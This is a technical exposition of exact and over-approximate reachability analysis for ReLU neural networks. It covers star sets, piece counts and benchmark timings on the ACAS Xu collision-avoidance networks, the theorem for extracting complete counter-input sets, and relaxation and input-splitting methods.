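Every ReLU can double the number of pieces, so a network with N ReLUs has at most 2^N pieces. Tran and colleagues prove this bound and add that the number of constraints in each piece grows only in proportion to N. The small network has four pieces, the maximum the bound allows. Both groups observe that the number of pieces is usually much smaller than the bound in practice.

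Geometry explains part of the gap. With two inputs and one hidden layer, each ReLU cuts the input set along a straight line, and N lines divide a plane into at most 1 + N + N(N − 1)/2 pieces. Three ReLUs therefore make at most 7 pieces rather than 2^3 = 8, and 500 make at most 125,251. With five inputs, the 50 ReLUs of one ACAS Xu layer can divide a piece into at most 2.4 million smaller pieces. Six layers can therefore make at most about 10^38 pieces, while the general bound is about 10^90.

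The actual counts are far lower still. Yang and colleagues ran their program on all 45 ACAS Xu networks, using eight parallel processes on a desktop computer. The table lists four of the networks. In a name like N5_7, the first number stands for the previous advisory and the second for the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

| Network | Pieces on the inputs of property 2 | Seconds | Pieces on the inputs of property 3 | Seconds |
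|---|---|---|---|---|
| N1_1 | 39,810 | 82 | 70,631 | 111 |
| N2_8 | 585,437 | 1,079 | 326 | 1.0 |
| N4_6 | 1,295,596 | 2,348 | 2,496 | 5.8 |
| N5_7 | 355,708 | 655 | 88 | 0.3 |

The highest count in each of the two columns is also the highest among all 45 networks, and N1_1 and N5_7 have the lowest. All the networks have the same layout, so the differences come from their weights and from the set of allowed inputs. Property 3 allows a far smaller set of inputs than property 2, so most networks have hundreds or thousands of times fewer pieces under property 3.

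NNV, which uses star sets, produced the same number of pieces in every run it finished, apart from one entry that looks like a copying error. It was much slower. It took 1,463 seconds on N1_1 with the inputs of property 3, and with the inputs of property 2 it finished only 14 of the 45 networks within the limit of five hours per network. Yang and colleagues think the linear programs are probably responsible.

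The counts in the earlier paper don't match as well. In 2019, Tran and colleagues found 421 pieces for N2_8 with the inputs of property 3, almost a third more than the 326 found in 2020. Neither paper explains the difference, but it may arise because the 2019 algorithm, as printed, computes each coordinate's range only once per layer. A split at one ReLU may fix the sign of the next one's input, but the algorithm would still split there and produce an empty piece. Empty pieces add computing time but don't make the result wrong.

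### How long it takes

Tran and colleagues report that their exact star-set method was 19 times faster than Reluplex on average, but they ran it on 90 processor cores, while Reluplex can use only one. For network N2_8 and property 3, Reluplex took 653 seconds. The star-set method, which also computed the whole reachable set, took 790 seconds on one core, 80 on ten and 31 on 90. Extra cores help this much because each piece passes through the remaining layers independently of the others.

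A verifier can also follow one piece to the output before starting the next. Ivashchenko and colleagues recommend this order for feed-forward networks because it saves memory and lets the verifier stop at the first counterexample if one is enough.

Whether computing the complete set is worthwhile depends on how often the verifier can reuse the output sets. Property 1, another of the ten ACAS Xu properties, has the same allowed inputs as property 2. ReluVal, a verifier that repeatedly divides the input set and bounds the outputs with interval arithmetic, proved property 1 for all 45 networks in 467 seconds. The face-lattice program took 31,312 seconds, or almost nine hours. For property 2, it could reuse the output sets and needed only another 255 seconds, while ReluVal took 28,019. Over both properties, the face-lattice program took 31,567 seconds to compute the complete description, about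 11% longer than the 28,486 seconds ReluVal took to check only whether the properties hold.

Yang and colleagues also found in these tests that all five networks the 2019 paper lists as safe for property 2 violate it. Reluplex, Marabou and ReluVal gave the same results, so the 2019 paper probably tested a different condition.

The number of neurons does not limit the method. Yang and colleagues analysed a network with 24 layers and 3,822 ReLUs but only three inputs in just under four hours, and found 236,062 pieces. Two smaller networks of the same kind, with 1,427 and 2,292 ReLUs, each had 25,312 pieces, so the 865 extra ReLUs caused no additional splits.

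Image classifiers are much harder. Tran and colleagues tested five networks that recognise handwritten digits from 784 pixels, allowing every pixel of one image to vary by a small amount. The smallest network had 140 neurons, fewer than half as many as an ACAS Xu network. The exact method proved that this network's answer stayed the same when pixels varied by up to 0.0058, but ran out of memory for larger variations. On the other four networks, with 250 to 4,000 neurons, it hit the one-hour time limit. The usual remedy is to replace the two halves of a split with a single larger set, but the result is then no longer exact.

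### Which activation functions allow an exact analysis

The construction relies only on the ReLU being piecewise linear. *Generalizing neural network verification to the family of piece-wise linear activation functions* (Antal, Ábrahám and Masara, 2025) extends it to every activation function with finitely many linear pieces. The verifier splits the star set into one part for each interval on which the function is linear. In each part, it multiplies the coordinate by the slope on that interval and adds the constant, which is again an affine map.

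Leaky ReLU, for example, multiplies negative numbers by a small constant instead of setting them to 0, so it needs two parts, like ReLU. Hard tanh leaves numbers between two limits unchanged and replaces all others with the nearer limit, so it needs three parts. A network of N such neurons can have up to 3^N pieces. Antal and colleagues also show that the exact method works for unbounded input sets without change.

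The activation function may even have a jump, as in binary neural networks, which use the sign function. It returns −1 for negative numbers and 1 for all others. Ivashchenko and colleagues split the star set as for a ReLU, but in each part they replace the coordinate with the constant 1 or −1.

Both halves of a ReLU split give 0 at z = 0, so the boundary can belong to both, but the sign function jumps at z = 0 and its value there is 1. If h1 in the small network were the sign of x1 + x2, its value at (0.5, −0.5) would be 1. A verifier that also included this point in the negative half would record the value −1 for it, which the network never produces there, and might then report a safe input as a counter-input. The negative half therefore needs the strict inequality z < 0. Linear programs only handle non-strict inequalities, so the standard method is to find the largest t for which z ≤ −t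 still has a solution. The half is non-empty exactly when t can be positive.

If all the hidden layers of a network use the sign function, only the first one can cause splits. After it, every coordinate in a piece is constant, so the piece is a single point, and later layers compute with that point. The piece's predicate still describes a whole region of inputs. On a binary network with 220 neurons, Ivashchenko and colleagues measured their method running at up to 3,600 times the speed of Marabou. It was slower than EEVBNN, which restricts the inputs to a finite grid. This restriction makes the problem easier but leaves out the points in between.

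Sigmoid and tanh are smooth curves with no straight pieces, so however finely a verifier divides the input set, the network is not affine on the parts. It generally maps a polytope of inputs to a curved set that no finite list of linear inequalities describes. Antal and colleagues write that computing the reachable set of such networks is undecidable in most cases, meaning that no algorithm can do it for every network. That claim may go beyond what anyone has proved, because both functions are built from the exponential function, and whether an algorithm can decide every statement about real numbers and exponentials is an open problem. In practice, verifiers over-approximate these functions. NNV, the toolbox that Tran and colleagues introduced, now includes sigmoid and tanh among its 48 types of layer, but it can't compute an exact reachable set through them with star sets.

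## From violating output sets to the complete set of counter-inputs

The exact analysis has divided the small network into four pieces, each with a formula for its output and a predicate describing its inputs. The remaining task is to find which of those inputs give y ≥ 1.5.

In the top triangle, for example, y = x1 + x2, and the outputs run from 0 to 2. The verifier isolates the unsafe ones by adding the constraint α1 + α2 ≥ 1.5 to the predicate. The stricter predicate, combined with the piece's centre and basis vectors, describes the unsafe outputs, from 1.5 to 2. Replacing them with the centre and basis vectors of the original square gives the inputs that produce those outputs, which form a triangle with corners (0.5, 1), (1, 1) and (0.75, 0.75).

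### The theorem and its proof

Tran and colleagues stated the general rule as a theorem in 2019. Suppose that the allowed inputs form the star set ⟨c, V, P⟩ and that an exact analysis returns the output pieces ⟨c1, V1, P1⟩, …, ⟨ck, Vk, Pk⟩. Cutting piece i with the unsafe set adds constraints to its predicate Pi but doesn't change its centre or basis vectors. Call the new predicate P̄i. The network is safe if and only if none of the predicates P̄1, …, P̄k has a solution. If some of them do, the complete counter-input set is

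C = the union of the star sets ⟨c, V, P̄i⟩ over every i for which P̄i has a solution.

The predicates come from the output pieces, but c and V come from the *input* set. Using ci and Vi instead would return the unsafe outputs.

The proof has two halves. (Vα is short for α1·v1 + … + αm·vm.)

*Every returned input is a counter-input.* Each returned input has the form x = c + Vα, where α satisfies some P̄i. The verifier only adds constraints to a predicate, so α also satisfies Pi and the original P, which makes x an allowed input. The network's output for x is ci + Viα, because the verifier changed the piece's centre and basis vectors in the same way as the network changes the piece's inputs. α also satisfies the constraints that the cut added, which hold exactly when this output is in the unsafe set.

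*No counter-input is missing.* Let x be any allowed input with an unsafe output. Then x = c + Vα for some α that satisfies P. Whenever the verifier split a piece at a ReLU, it kept both halves, so α satisfies the predicate Pi of at least one final piece, and the output of x is ci + Viα. Since this output is unsafe, α also satisfies the constraints that the cut added. Therefore α satisfies P̄i, and x is in the returned set.

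Ivashchenko and colleagues prove the same result for binary networks. They spell out the first half of the proof using the coefficients that inputs and outputs share, and rely on the exactness of the reachable set for the second half.

### The procedure

In practice, the theorem gives the following steps:

1. Compute the exact reachable set. Keep every piece ⟨ci, Vi, Pi⟩, along with c and V from the input set.
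2. Write the unsafe set as a list of linear inequalities H·y ≤ g.
3. For each piece, substitute y = ci + Viα. Each inequality becomes (H·Vi)·α ≤ g − H·ci. Add these inequalities to Pi to obtain P̄i.
4. Test with a linear program whether P̄i has a solution. If it has none, discard the piece.
5. Store ⟨c, V, P̄i⟩ for each remaining piece.
6. Return the union of the stored star sets. If there are none, report that the network is safe.

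One way to do the test in step 4 is to relax every inequality in P̄i by the same amount t and use linear programming to find the smallest t that permits a solution. The unrelaxed P̄i has a solution exactly when this t is 0 or less.

For the top triangle, the smallest t is −0.125, reached at α1 = 0.75, α2 = 0.875, so the test also gives a concrete counter-input, (0.75, 0.875), with an output of 1.625. In the left-hand triangle, where y = 0 for every input, the new constraint is 0 ≥ 1.5, which no coefficients can satisfy, and the smallest t is 1.5. If every output in a piece were the same unsafe number, the constraint would hold for all coefficients and the whole piece would belong to C. In a binary network whose hidden layers all use the sign function, every piece has a constant output, so each piece is entirely safe or entirely unsafe.

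Tran and colleagues also bound the number and size of these tests. A network with N ReLUs needs at most 2^N tests, one per piece. If the input set has p constraints and m coefficients and the unsafe set has s constraints, each test involves at most N + p + s constraints in m unknowns. For property 2 of ACAS Xu, the limit is 300 + 10 + 4 = 314 inequalities in five unknowns, which an ordinary solver can handle almost instantly.

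### The exact set for the small network

The procedure gives these results for the four pieces:

| Piece | Constraint added | Corners of the counter-input piece | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| right-hand triangle | 2·α1 ≥ 1.5 | (0.75, −0.75), (0.75, 0.75), (1, 1), (1, −1) | 0.4375 |
| top triangle | α1 + α2 ≥ 1.5 | (0.5, 1), (1, 1), (0.75, 0.75) | 0.0625 |
| bottom triangle | α1 − α2 ≥ 1.5 | (0.5, −1), (1, −1), (0.75, −0.75) | 0.0625 |
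| left-hand triangle | 0 ≥ 1.5 | none | 0 |

Three of the four pieces contain counter-inputs. Neighbouring pieces share only edges, which have no area, so the total area of the counter-inputs is 0.5625. The square has an area of 4, so 14.06% of the allowed inputs violate the property.

The three pieces together form a vertical strip along the right edge of the square, with a pointed extension to the left at the top and another at the bottom. This shape is not convex because (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1) both give y = 1.5 and belong to C, but their midpoint (0.5, 0) gives y = 1 and is outside C.

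A single list of linear inequalities therefore cannot describe C. The smallest convex set that contains C is the rectangle where x1 is at least 0.5. It has an area of 1, and 44% of it is safe. The engineer who blocked all inputs with x1 above 0.75 blocked only unsafe inputs, but missed one ninth of C, the two tips to the left of x1 = 0.75.

### Moving the unsafe set back to the inputs

Yang and colleagues obtain the same set from their transformation tuples ⟨Q, M, d⟩, in which Q is a polytope of inputs and Mx + d is the output for each x in Q. If one side of the unsafe set is the half-space a·y + k ≤ 0, the substitution they use for ReLU boundaries turns it into

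(aM)·x + (a·d + k) ≤ 0.

This is a half-space of inputs, and its intersection with Q is exactly the set of inputs in Q whose outputs lie in the original half-space. The calculation is the same as in step 3, with x in place of the coefficients.

For the small network, y ≥ 1.5 becomes −y + 1.5 ≤ 0, so a = −1 and k = 1.5. In the top triangle, M = (1, 1) and d = 0, which gives −x1 − x2 + 1.5 ≤ 0. At the triangle's vertices (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (1, 1), the left side equals 1.5, 1.5 and −0.5. Only (1, 1) is unsafe, so the boundary crosses the two edges that meet there. The crossing points (0.75, 0.75) and (0.5, 1), together with (1, 1), are the corners in the table.

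Yang and colleagues suggest testing whether a piece is unsafe by looking for vertices inside the translated half-spaces. With one half-space this test is exact, because a linear expression reaches its lowest value over a polytope at a vertex. With several half-spaces it can miss violations. Suppose outputs between 0.9 and 1.1 were unsafe. The vertices of the top triangle have outputs 0, 0 and 2, all safe, but the point (0, 1) on its upper edge has output 1. To be certain, the verifier has to cut the piece with each half-space in turn and check whether anything is left. Yang and colleagues use these cuts to extract the unsafe inputs.

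### When the unsafe set is a union

Tran and colleagues define the *safe* outputs by a list of linear constraints that must all hold, so an output is unsafe if it breaks any one of them. The theorem works as written when there is only one constraint, because the unsafe set is then a half-space. With two or more, the unsafe set is generally a union of half-spaces, and intersecting a piece with that union doesn't usually leave the single star set, with a single predicate P̄i, that the theorem's notation implies.

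The verifier solves this by cutting each piece once for every constraint. If the safe set has s constraints, each piece yields up to s predicates, each for the outputs that break one constraint, and the verifier returns a star set for each predicate that has a solution. The proof still holds because an unsafe output breaks at least one constraint, so it appears in at least one cut. The maximum number of feasibility tests rises from 2^N to s·2^N, but each test now includes only one constraint from the unsafe set.

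The resulting pieces can overlap, since an output may break several constraints at once. Suppose the small network returned h1 and h2 as two separate outputs, and both had to stay at or below 0.8. In the right-hand triangle, h1 and h2 each exceed 0.8 on a region of area 0.36. The two regions share a triangle of area 0.04, which contains the point (0.9, 0), where h1 and h2 are both 0.9. The counter-inputs in the right-hand triangle therefore cover an area of 0.36 + 0.36 − 0.04 = 0.68.

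The union is still correct if pieces overlap, and a program that only checks whether an input belongs to C can ignore the overlap. But adding up the pieces' volumes would count the shared part twice, and sampling from the pieces in proportion to their volumes would draw points from the shared part too often. To prevent this, the verifier can add to each cut the condition that all earlier constraints hold. In the example, the cut for h2 would then also require h1 ≤ 0.8. *PREMAP* (2024), which describes a framework for approximating preimages, defines its result as a *disjoint* union of polytopes, in which no point satisfies the constraints of two polytopes. The three pieces of the small network are not quite disjoint by this definition, since neighbours share an edge.

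Many properties, including properties 2 and 3 of ACAS Xu, don't have this problem because their unsafe set is already a polytope. A requirement that "clear of conflict" always be the best advisory, the opposite of property 3, would need four separate cuts, because the network would violate it whenever any other advisory scored lower. Ivashchenko and colleagues define the unsafe set directly as a list of linear constraints, so they don't need to take a complement. A user with a union of unsafe sets would have to run their extraction method once for each set.

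### Results on ACAS Xu

Tran and colleagues demonstrated the theorem on the ACAS Xu network N2_8. They had already computed its reachable set, which has 421 pieces, and found that the network satisfied what they call property 3. They kept the same allowed inputs but chose a new unsafe set, in which "clear of conflict" scores at least 15.8 and a strong right turn scores at most 15.09. They give no operational reason for these thresholds, which seem chosen only to give an example of a violation. Sixty of the 421 pieces reached the new unsafe set. The program built the complete counter-input set, a union of 60 star sets, in 0.9893 seconds.

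The allowed inputs in this experiment may not be those of property 3 as Katz and colleagues defined it. The 2019 paper's property numbers are probably one lower than theirs, so its "property 3" would be their property 4, in which the intruder is straight ahead and flying away more slowly than the ownship. This would explain why the paper lists five networks as safe for "property 2" although they violate Katz and colleagues' property 2. It would also explain why the count of 421 differs from the 326 pieces that Yang and colleagues later found for N2_8 on the inputs of property 3, and it is a simpler explanation than empty pieces.

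Yang and colleagues extracted the complete set of counterexample inputs for network N1_2 and property 2 of the original list. The set is a union of 104 polytopes. Every input in these polytopes violates the property, and no other allowed input does.

Both unsafe sets are single polytopes, so each linear region contributes at most one piece to the result. The 60 star sets and the 104 polytopes can therefore overlap only along their boundaries.

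### Why extraction costs so little

Verifying the original property on N2_8 took 31 seconds on 90 processor cores, while building the counter-input set took about one second. In Tran and colleagues' ACAS Xu experiments, computing the reachable set took 95% of the verification time on average, and comparing it with the unsafe set took the rest.

The number of linear programs explains most of this. Once the reachable set has been computed, c and V are known and step 3 has produced P̄i, so the verifier needs only one feasibility test per piece, or 421 tests for N2_8. Computing the reachable set can take two linear programs for every ReLU a piece passes through. With 300 ReLUs, that is up to 600 for each final piece, or about 250,000 in all. The true number is lower because pieces that separate late share their earlier steps.

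Extraction also never splits a piece, whereas the earlier steps can double the number of pieces at every ReLU. Even in the worst case, extraction time grows only in proportion to the number of pieces already in memory. However, if there are too many pieces to compute or store, the verifier never reaches this stage.

### One reachable set for many questions

The procedure doesn't use the unsafe set until step 2, so an engineer who changes the unsafe set can keep the reachable set and repeat only the part that takes little computation. Tran and colleagues did this for N2_8, and Yang and colleagues did it for properties 1 and 2.

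In the small network, the same four pieces give the counter-inputs for every threshold at once. If outputs of t or more are unsafe, with t above 0 and at most 2, the area of C is

1 − t²/4 + (2 − t)²/2.

The first two terms come from the right-hand triangle, and the last comes from the top and bottom triangles together. For t = 1.5, the area is 0.5625, as before. Raising the threshold to 1.8 reduces it to 0.21, or 5.25% of the square.

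The engineer can also restrict the allowed inputs without repeating the analysis. If x2 can never be negative, adding the constraint α2 ≥ 0 to every predicate gives the exact reachable set for the upper half of the square, because the coefficients are still the inputs. Yang and colleagues propose using this to build a library. They would divide a wide range of inputs into smaller sets, compute the output sets for each, and look them up whenever a new question concerns inputs in that range.

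Inputs outside the original set need a new analysis. So does a network whose weights have changed, for example through retraining, because the old pieces describe the network with its old weights.

### The answer itself can be enormous

A faster way of computing the reachable set would not make every counter-input set manageable, because some of these sets have no short description as a union of polytopes. The building block that Sälzer and Lange used in their proof provides an example. With ε = 0.1, the function

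ReLU(0.1 − x) + ReLU(x − 0.9)

equals 0.1 at x = 0 and x = 1 and is smaller everywhere in between. Add up one copy of it for each of 20 inputs, all between 0 and 1, and call the sum unsafe when it reaches 2. This happens only if every input is exactly 0 or 1, so the counter-inputs are the 2^20 corners of a 20-dimensional cube, more than a million isolated points. No polytope inside C can contain two of them, because it would also have to contain their midpoint, which is safe. Any exact description as a union of polytopes therefore needs more than a million polytopes, although the network has only 40 ReLUs.

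*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) describes computing exact preimages as #P-hard and therefore infeasible in general. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a 3SAT formula, whereas an NP-hard problem is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) likewise names exponential complexity as the main problem with listing every output region and the inputs that belong to it.

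Exact computation can be slow even for tiny networks. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks* (2023) reports tests on nine networks for another collision-avoidance system, VCAS, which advises on vertical manoeuvres. Each network has one hidden layer of just 21 neurons. The task was to find the inputs on which the first of nine outputs is the highest. On average, the exact preimage had 131 polytopes and took 564 times as long to compute as an approximation with 12. The time depends on which exact method is used, so this ratio may not hold for star sets or face lattices.

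### Was this the only method?

In 2019, Tran and colleagues wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, only their approach could construct a complete counter-input set. The claim was reasonable for the verifiers they compared, since Reluplex returns a single counter-input and methods based on over-approximation don't return an exact set. Xiang and colleagues had already computed exact output sets as unions of polytopes in 2017, but without the shared coefficients that link each output polytope back to its inputs.

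However, it goes too far as a claim about what was possible, because a complete solver could have built the same set through repeated calls. Each counter-input the solver finds determines a state for every ReLU. With those states fixed, the network is affine, so a list of linear inequalities describes all counter-inputs with the same states. The user stores this list, excludes that combination of states, and runs the solver again, repeating until it returns UNSAT. The process must end because there are finitely many combinations. It might be very slow, because every call is a new verification problem and the last one must prove that all remaining inputs are safe.

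Other exact methods appeared within about a year. One was the face-lattice method, which comes partly from the same group. Matoba and Fleuret, in *Exact Preimages of Neural Network Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, constructed the exact preimages of a network's decisions to check that the decisions were as intended. Vincent and Schwager (2020), in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, computed preimages without following sets through the network layer by layer.

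Their algorithm starts from a single input and runs the network on it to see which ReLUs are active. For the small network, it might start at (0.9, 0), where both ReLUs are active. Each ReLU's state gives one linear inequality, here x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≥ 0. Together with the bounds of the square, these inequalities describe the right-hand triangle. The algorithm computes the formula y = 2·x1 for this triangle and can immediately extract the inputs with y ≥ 1.5.

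The algorithm then crosses each side of the region into the neighbouring region. Crossing x1 − x2 = 0 switches h2 off and leads to the top triangle, while crossing x1 + x2 = 0 switches h1 off and leads to the bottom triangle. From either triangle it reaches the left-hand one, and then no new regions remain. In a larger network, most of the inequalities are redundant because the others already imply them. The algorithm first removes these, using up to one linear program per inequality, so that it looks for neighbours only across the region's actual sides.

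In tests on ACAS Xu, Vincent and Schwager's method found unsafe inputs many times faster than the fastest exact method they knew of, but took about twice as long to prove that there were none. They attribute the faster search to being able to stop at the first unsafe region, whereas layer-by-layer methods must compute the whole reachable set. This holds for methods that finish each layer before starting the next, but a star-set verifier that follows one piece at a time to the output can also stop early. Their method has a clearer advantage in memory. It can write each finished region to disk and keep in memory only which ReLUs were active there, while a layer-by-layer method must keep a piece in memory as long as later neurons might still split it.

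The algorithm has to visit every linear region to be sure of finding all the counter-inputs, so it can't stop early. Starting from one unsafe region and visiting only unsafe neighbours would work in the small network, because C is connected. But this search can miss counter-inputs when they form disconnected sets, as they do at the corners of the cube.

The more recent *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) stores the pieces more compactly using hybrid zonotopes, which combine continuous coefficients with variables that take only two values. A two-valued variable can record whether a ReLU is active, so one object can represent many polytopes without listing them. The user limits how many ReLUs are represented exactly, and the method chooses those for which an approximation would add the most area. If the limit covers every ReLU that needs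 exact representation, the computed sets are exact, both from inputs to outputs and from unsafe states back to the states that lead to them. With a lower limit, the sets are over-approximations.

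## When the output set is only an over-approximation

When an exact analysis would run out of memory or time, the verifier can stop splitting the set at each ReLU whose input takes both signs. It instead encloses both halves in one larger set, so it handles only one set, however many ReLUs the network has.

The final set is an over-approximation of R, so it can still prove safety. An overlap with the unsafe set no longer proves a violation, because the overlap may consist entirely of outputs the network never produces. Tracing the overlap back to the inputs gives the complete counter-input set plus some inputs that do not violate the property.

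### The triangle relaxation

Suppose that z, the input of a ReLU, lies between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. The graph of the ReLU is a bent line that runs from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and then up to (u, u). The triangle relaxation allows the output h to take any value for which (z, h) lies in the triangle with these three corners:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The first two inequalities correspond to the two parts of the bent line, and the third corresponds to the straight line that joins its ends. Together they define a triangle, which is the smallest convex set that contains the whole bent line. Its area is |l|·u/2, so the relaxation gets tighter as the bounds move closer to zero.

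In a star set, the verifier sets the neuron's coordinate to 0 in the centre and in every basis vector, as it does for the negative half of a split. It then adds a new basis vector, with coefficient h, that has a 1 in that coordinate and 0 everywhere else, and adds the three inequalities to the predicate. *Counter-Example Guided Abstract Refinement for Verification of Neural Networks* (Demarchi and Guidotti, 2022) gives an algorithm with a separate setting for every neuron, so that one run can relax some ReLUs and split the set exactly at others.

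Both ReLUs of the small network have l = −2 and u = 2. With α3 for h1 and α4 for h2, the new constraints are

- α3 ≥ 0, α3 ≥ α1 + α2, α3 ≤ (α1 + α2)/2 + 1
- α4 ≥ 0, α4 ≥ α1 − α2, α4 ≤ (α1 − α2)/2 + 1

and the output is y = α3 + α4.

Each relaxed ReLU adds one coefficient and three inequalities, so the linear programs grow from layer to layer. For property 2 of ACAS Xu, the relaxed analysis produces a single star set with at most 305 coefficients and 910 inequalities. The exact analysis produces up to 2^300 star sets with only five coefficients each, so it requires far more linear programs.

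### What comes back to the input side

α1 and α2 alone determine the output in the exact analysis, but in the relaxed analysis the output also depends on α3 and α4, which can vary while the input stays the same. At (−0.5, 0), for example, both ReLUs receive −0.5 and output 0, but the triangles allow each ReLU's output to take any value from 0 to 0.75. The relaxed output at this input therefore ranges from 0 to 1.5.

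Demarchi and Guidotti point out that the extra coefficients invalidate the theorem on the complete counter-input set, and conclude that there is no way to compute that set from an over-approximation. The set can't even be written in the theorem's notation, because the input star set has two basis vectors and the predicate now has four coefficients.

A weaker result still holds. If the verifier gives each extra coefficient a basis vector of zeros in the input star set, the theorem's formula returns every input for which *some* choice of the extra coefficients leads to an unsafe output. This set includes every counter-input, because the values that the neurons really compute for it satisfy the triangle constraints and give the real, unsafe output. The set also contains safe inputs for which only an unreal choice of α3 and α4 leads to an unsafe output.

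For the small network, adding the two upper limits gives

y ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 = x1 + 2.

The relaxation therefore allows an output of 1.5 or more exactly when x1 ≥ −0.5. This condition flags 75% of the square, but only 14.06% violates the property. More than four fifths of the flagged inputs are spurious counterexamples, including (−0.5, 0), whose true output is 0.

The flagged set still has its uses. An engineer who blocks all of it can be certain that every remaining input is safe, just as with the exact set, but also blocks 61% of the square for no reason. The flagged share is also an upper limit on the share of counter-inputs. (A certified inner approximation has the opposite defect, since it contains only counter-inputs but may miss some.)

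### "Safe", "unknown" and "unsafe"

Changing the small network's threshold changes what the same relaxation can prove. The relaxation's upper bound, x1 + 2, never exceeds 3, while the network's true maximum is 2.

| Unsafe outputs | Flagged inputs | True counter-inputs | Verdict from the relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| y ≥ 3.5 | none | none | safe |
| y ≥ 2.5 | x1 ≥ 0.5 (25% of the square) | none | unknown |
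| y ≥ 1.5 | x1 ≥ −0.5 (75% of the square) | 14.06% of the square | unknown |

In the last two cases, the relaxed output set overlaps the unsafe set, and neither the overlap nor the size of the flagged set shows whether the violation is real. To establish the violation at 1.5, the verifier has to run the network on a concrete input. The point (1, 0), where the relaxed output is highest, has a true output of 2, so it is a counter-input for the threshold 1.5 and a spurious counterexample for the threshold 2.5.

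How often "unknown" comes up depends on how tight the relaxation is. In their 2020 experiments, Tran and colleagues compared three kinds of analysis on all 45 ACAS Xu networks. One used zonotopes, which are star sets whose only constraints keep each coefficient between −1 and 1. A zonotope can't represent a triangle, so the usual relaxation replaces it with a parallelogram that allows every h from uz/(u − l) to u(z − l)/(u − l). The parallelogram has twice the area of the triangle and allows negative outputs. But the verifier can compute a zonotope's bounds from sums of absolute values, without solving linear programs.

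| Analysis | Networks proved safe on property 3 | Total seconds | Networks proved safe on property 4 | Total seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zonotopes | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Star sets with triangles | 29 | 52 | 32 | 19 |
| Exact star sets | 42 | 1,371 | 42 | 470 |

For each property, 42 of the networks are safe and three are unsafe. The triangles therefore left 13 safe networks undecided on property 3 and ten on property 4, plus the three unsafe networks each time. Trying the triangles first is still worthwhile because they take about 4% as long as the exact analysis and settle about two thirds of the networks.

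### Searching and splitting after an "unknown"

When the result is "unknown", the verifier can search for a real counterexample, tighten the over-approximation, or fall back on exact analysis. Most tools combine these methods.

In the small network, restricting random search to the flagged set raises the chance that a random input is a counter-input only from 14.06% to 18.75%. With the threshold at 2.5, no search can succeed because there are no counter-inputs.

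Demarchi and Guidotti choose a random point in the overlap between the over-approximation and the unsafe set, then search for an input that produces it. The search samples random points around a starting input, keeps the one whose output is closest to the target, and repeats from there. The network may never produce the target output, but the search can still find an unsafe input. In the small network with the original threshold, for example, the target might be 2.7. No input produces 2.7, but the closest the search can get is the right-hand edge of the square, where the output is 2, which is also unsafe.

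The other approach is to divide the input set and analyse each part separately. Smaller parts give tighter bounds on every ReLU, and so smaller triangles. With the threshold at 2.5, cutting the square at x1 = 0 proves the left half safe, because its relaxed output stays below 1.34, but the right half still reaches 2.67. Cutting the right half at x1 = 0.5 leaves two strips that reach at most 1.8 and 2.4, so the whole square is safe. This took five analyses, including the first one of the whole square. In networks with many inputs, the number of parts can grow exponentially.

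### Discarding inputs that are already proved safe

The first of those five analyses already showed that no input with x1 below 0.5 can reach 2.5, but the splitting did not use this result. *Out of the Shadows* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2025) uses such results to shrink the input set before splitting it.

One approach uses zonotopes, each represented as the image of a cube of coefficients under an affine map, with every coefficient ranging from −1 to 1. The network's layers change the map but, as with star sets, leave the input's coefficients unchanged, so a constraint on the outputs becomes a constraint on the inputs.

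The difficulty is again the extra coefficients. Write β for the coefficients of the input and ε for those that the relaxation added, so that every output in the over-approximation has the form

y = c + Gβ + Eε.

For an unsafe set a·y ≤ b, substituting y gives

(aG)·β ≤ b − a·c − (aE)·ε.

The verifier doesn't know ε, but each of its entries lies between −1 and 1. The right-hand side is therefore never larger than b − a·c + |aE|, where |aE| is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of aE. Every counter-input satisfies

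(aG)·β ≤ b − a·c + |aE|,

and the verifier can discard all inputs that don't. If the unsafe set has several sides, the verifier applies this to each side separately. The result may then be larger than necessary, because ε can take a different worst value for each side.

For the small network, the parallelograms give y = x1 + 1 + ε1/2 + ε2/2. The unsafe set y ≥ 2.5 can be written as −y ≤ −2.5, so the constraint becomes −x1 ≤ −2.5 + 1 + 1, or x1 ≥ 0.5. The verifier discards the rest of the square and then analyses only the remaining strip. The two ReLUs now receive values from −0.5 to 2 instead of −2 to 2, and the relaxed output is at most 2.4. This is below 2.5, so two analyses are enough to prove the network safe without any splitting.

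With the original threshold of 1.5, the same steps move the left edge of the flagged set from −0.5 to −0.1875, then to about 0.008. Repeating them never moves the edge past x1 = 1/3, although the leftmost true counter-inputs are at 0.5. Both ReLUs still change sign in the remaining strip, so the verifier has to split to get closer.

In a worked example by Koller and colleagues, the first cut is exact. The unsafe set depends on only one neuron, which is never negative on the allowed inputs, so its relaxation adds no error and the eighth of the input set left after the cut consists entirely of counter-inputs.

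Their full algorithm keeps a queue of input sets that starts with only the original one. It takes a set from the queue and computes an over-approximation of its outputs. If this doesn't overlap the unsafe set, the algorithm drops the input set. Otherwise, it looks for a counter-input in the input set. For each side of the unsafe set, it sets every coefficient to the end of its range that moves the output furthest towards that side, and runs the network on the resulting input. If the output is unsafe, the algorithm stops and returns this input. If it finds no counter-input, it discards the inputs it has proved safe, splits the remaining set and puts the parts in the queue. If the queue becomes empty, the network is safe.

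For the small network with the threshold at 1.5, this finds the counter-input (1, 0) on the first attempt. (The paper's formula has the wrong sign and would give (−1, 0), where the output is 0.) On a benchmark of sentence classifiers, the method found 621 counter-inputs, while a one-step gradient attack found 274.

Discarding safe inputs greatly reduced splitting on ACAS Xu. The table gives the average number of input sets that the algorithm analysed.

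| Discarding | Property 1 | Property 3 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1,073.4 | 24,785.6 |
| from the output straight to the input | 406.9 | 1,983.0 |
| layer by layer | 406.1 | 1,024.3 |

The layer-by-layer version carries the unsafe set back one layer at a time, so each step is affected only by errors from later layers. This almost halves the number of input sets again on property 3 but makes no real difference on property 1.

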